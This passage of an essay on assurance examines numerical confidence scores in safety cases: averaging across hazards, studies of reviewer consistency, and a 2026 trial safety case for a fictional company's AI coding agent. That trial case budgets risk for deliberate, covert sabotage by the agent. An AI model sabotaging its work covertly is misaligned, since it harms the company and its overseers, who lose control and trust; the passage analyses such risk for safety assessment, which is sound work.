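Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply that their new method is not susceptible to these counterexamples. They require reviewers to check the logic and resolve defeaters before calculating a score, and a hazard with strong contrary evidence should fail at that stage. The arithmetic alone offers less protection because it takes a weighted average across separate hazards. With equal weights, 20 hazards at 80 per cent confidence and one at 5 per cent give an average of 76 per cent, almost the same as in the masking example. Yet the chance that the developers have dealt with all 21 hazards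 is at most 5 per cent. A safety case that needs every hazard under control should therefore not use the average as its confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby give historical examples for and against numerical estimates. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

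*CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of undated slides from SRI, the American research institute where Rushby works, describes a more modest use of confidence scores. The scores help assessors find weak parts of an argument and compare arguments, but do not determine the overall decision. This use needs less proof, although a misleading score could still distract assessors from the real weakness.

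### How people judge safety arguments

Scores would matter less if reviewers judged arguments reliably without them. Graydon and Holloway describe two studies of this, both by inventors of scoring techniques. In the first, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When students judged the same step twice, their two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of step. The students' answers differed from the technique's by about as much, 0.7 to 1.1 points.

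The technique therefore agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with themselves. But Cyra and Górski had used the students' answers to set up the technique, which made agreement more likely. Students may also judge differently from experienced assessors, and agreement doesn't show that either the students or the technique was right. The students' inconsistency is a problem for the van's assessor, whose conclusion depends on distinguishing 95 per cent confidence from 99.5 per cent.

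In the second study, Nair and colleagues presented their technique to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. The survey measured the experts' opinions, not whether the technique improves accuracy, and people often give the answer they think the researchers want.

Graydon and Holloway propose stricter tests. Different people should reach similar scores for the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should score alike, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. The last test is difficult for whole systems, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep safety arguments confidential. It would be easier for classifiers. Researchers could score the arguments for 100 sign classifiers, test each classifier on thousands of new signs, and see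 whether the classifiers with higher-scoring arguments met their bounds more often.

### Numerical claims for general-purpose AI

Safety cases for general-purpose AI now also make numerical top claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a trial case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. Its top claim is that the agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of over $10 million.

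Barrett and colleagues divide this allowance equally between harms with and without human malice, then divide the half for harms without malice equally between mistakes and deliberate, covert sabotage by the agent. In their list of defeaters, they note that the target has no derivation and no confidence assessment. They consider the case too immature to score, and use it to support further investment in safety controls, not immediate deployment.

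Testing alone could hardly support such a claim. By the rule for clean runs, 95 per cent confidence would require about 30,000 independent three-month deployments without unacceptable harm, or roughly 7,500 years of operation, so almost all the confidence would have to come from the argument about the agent and its controls.
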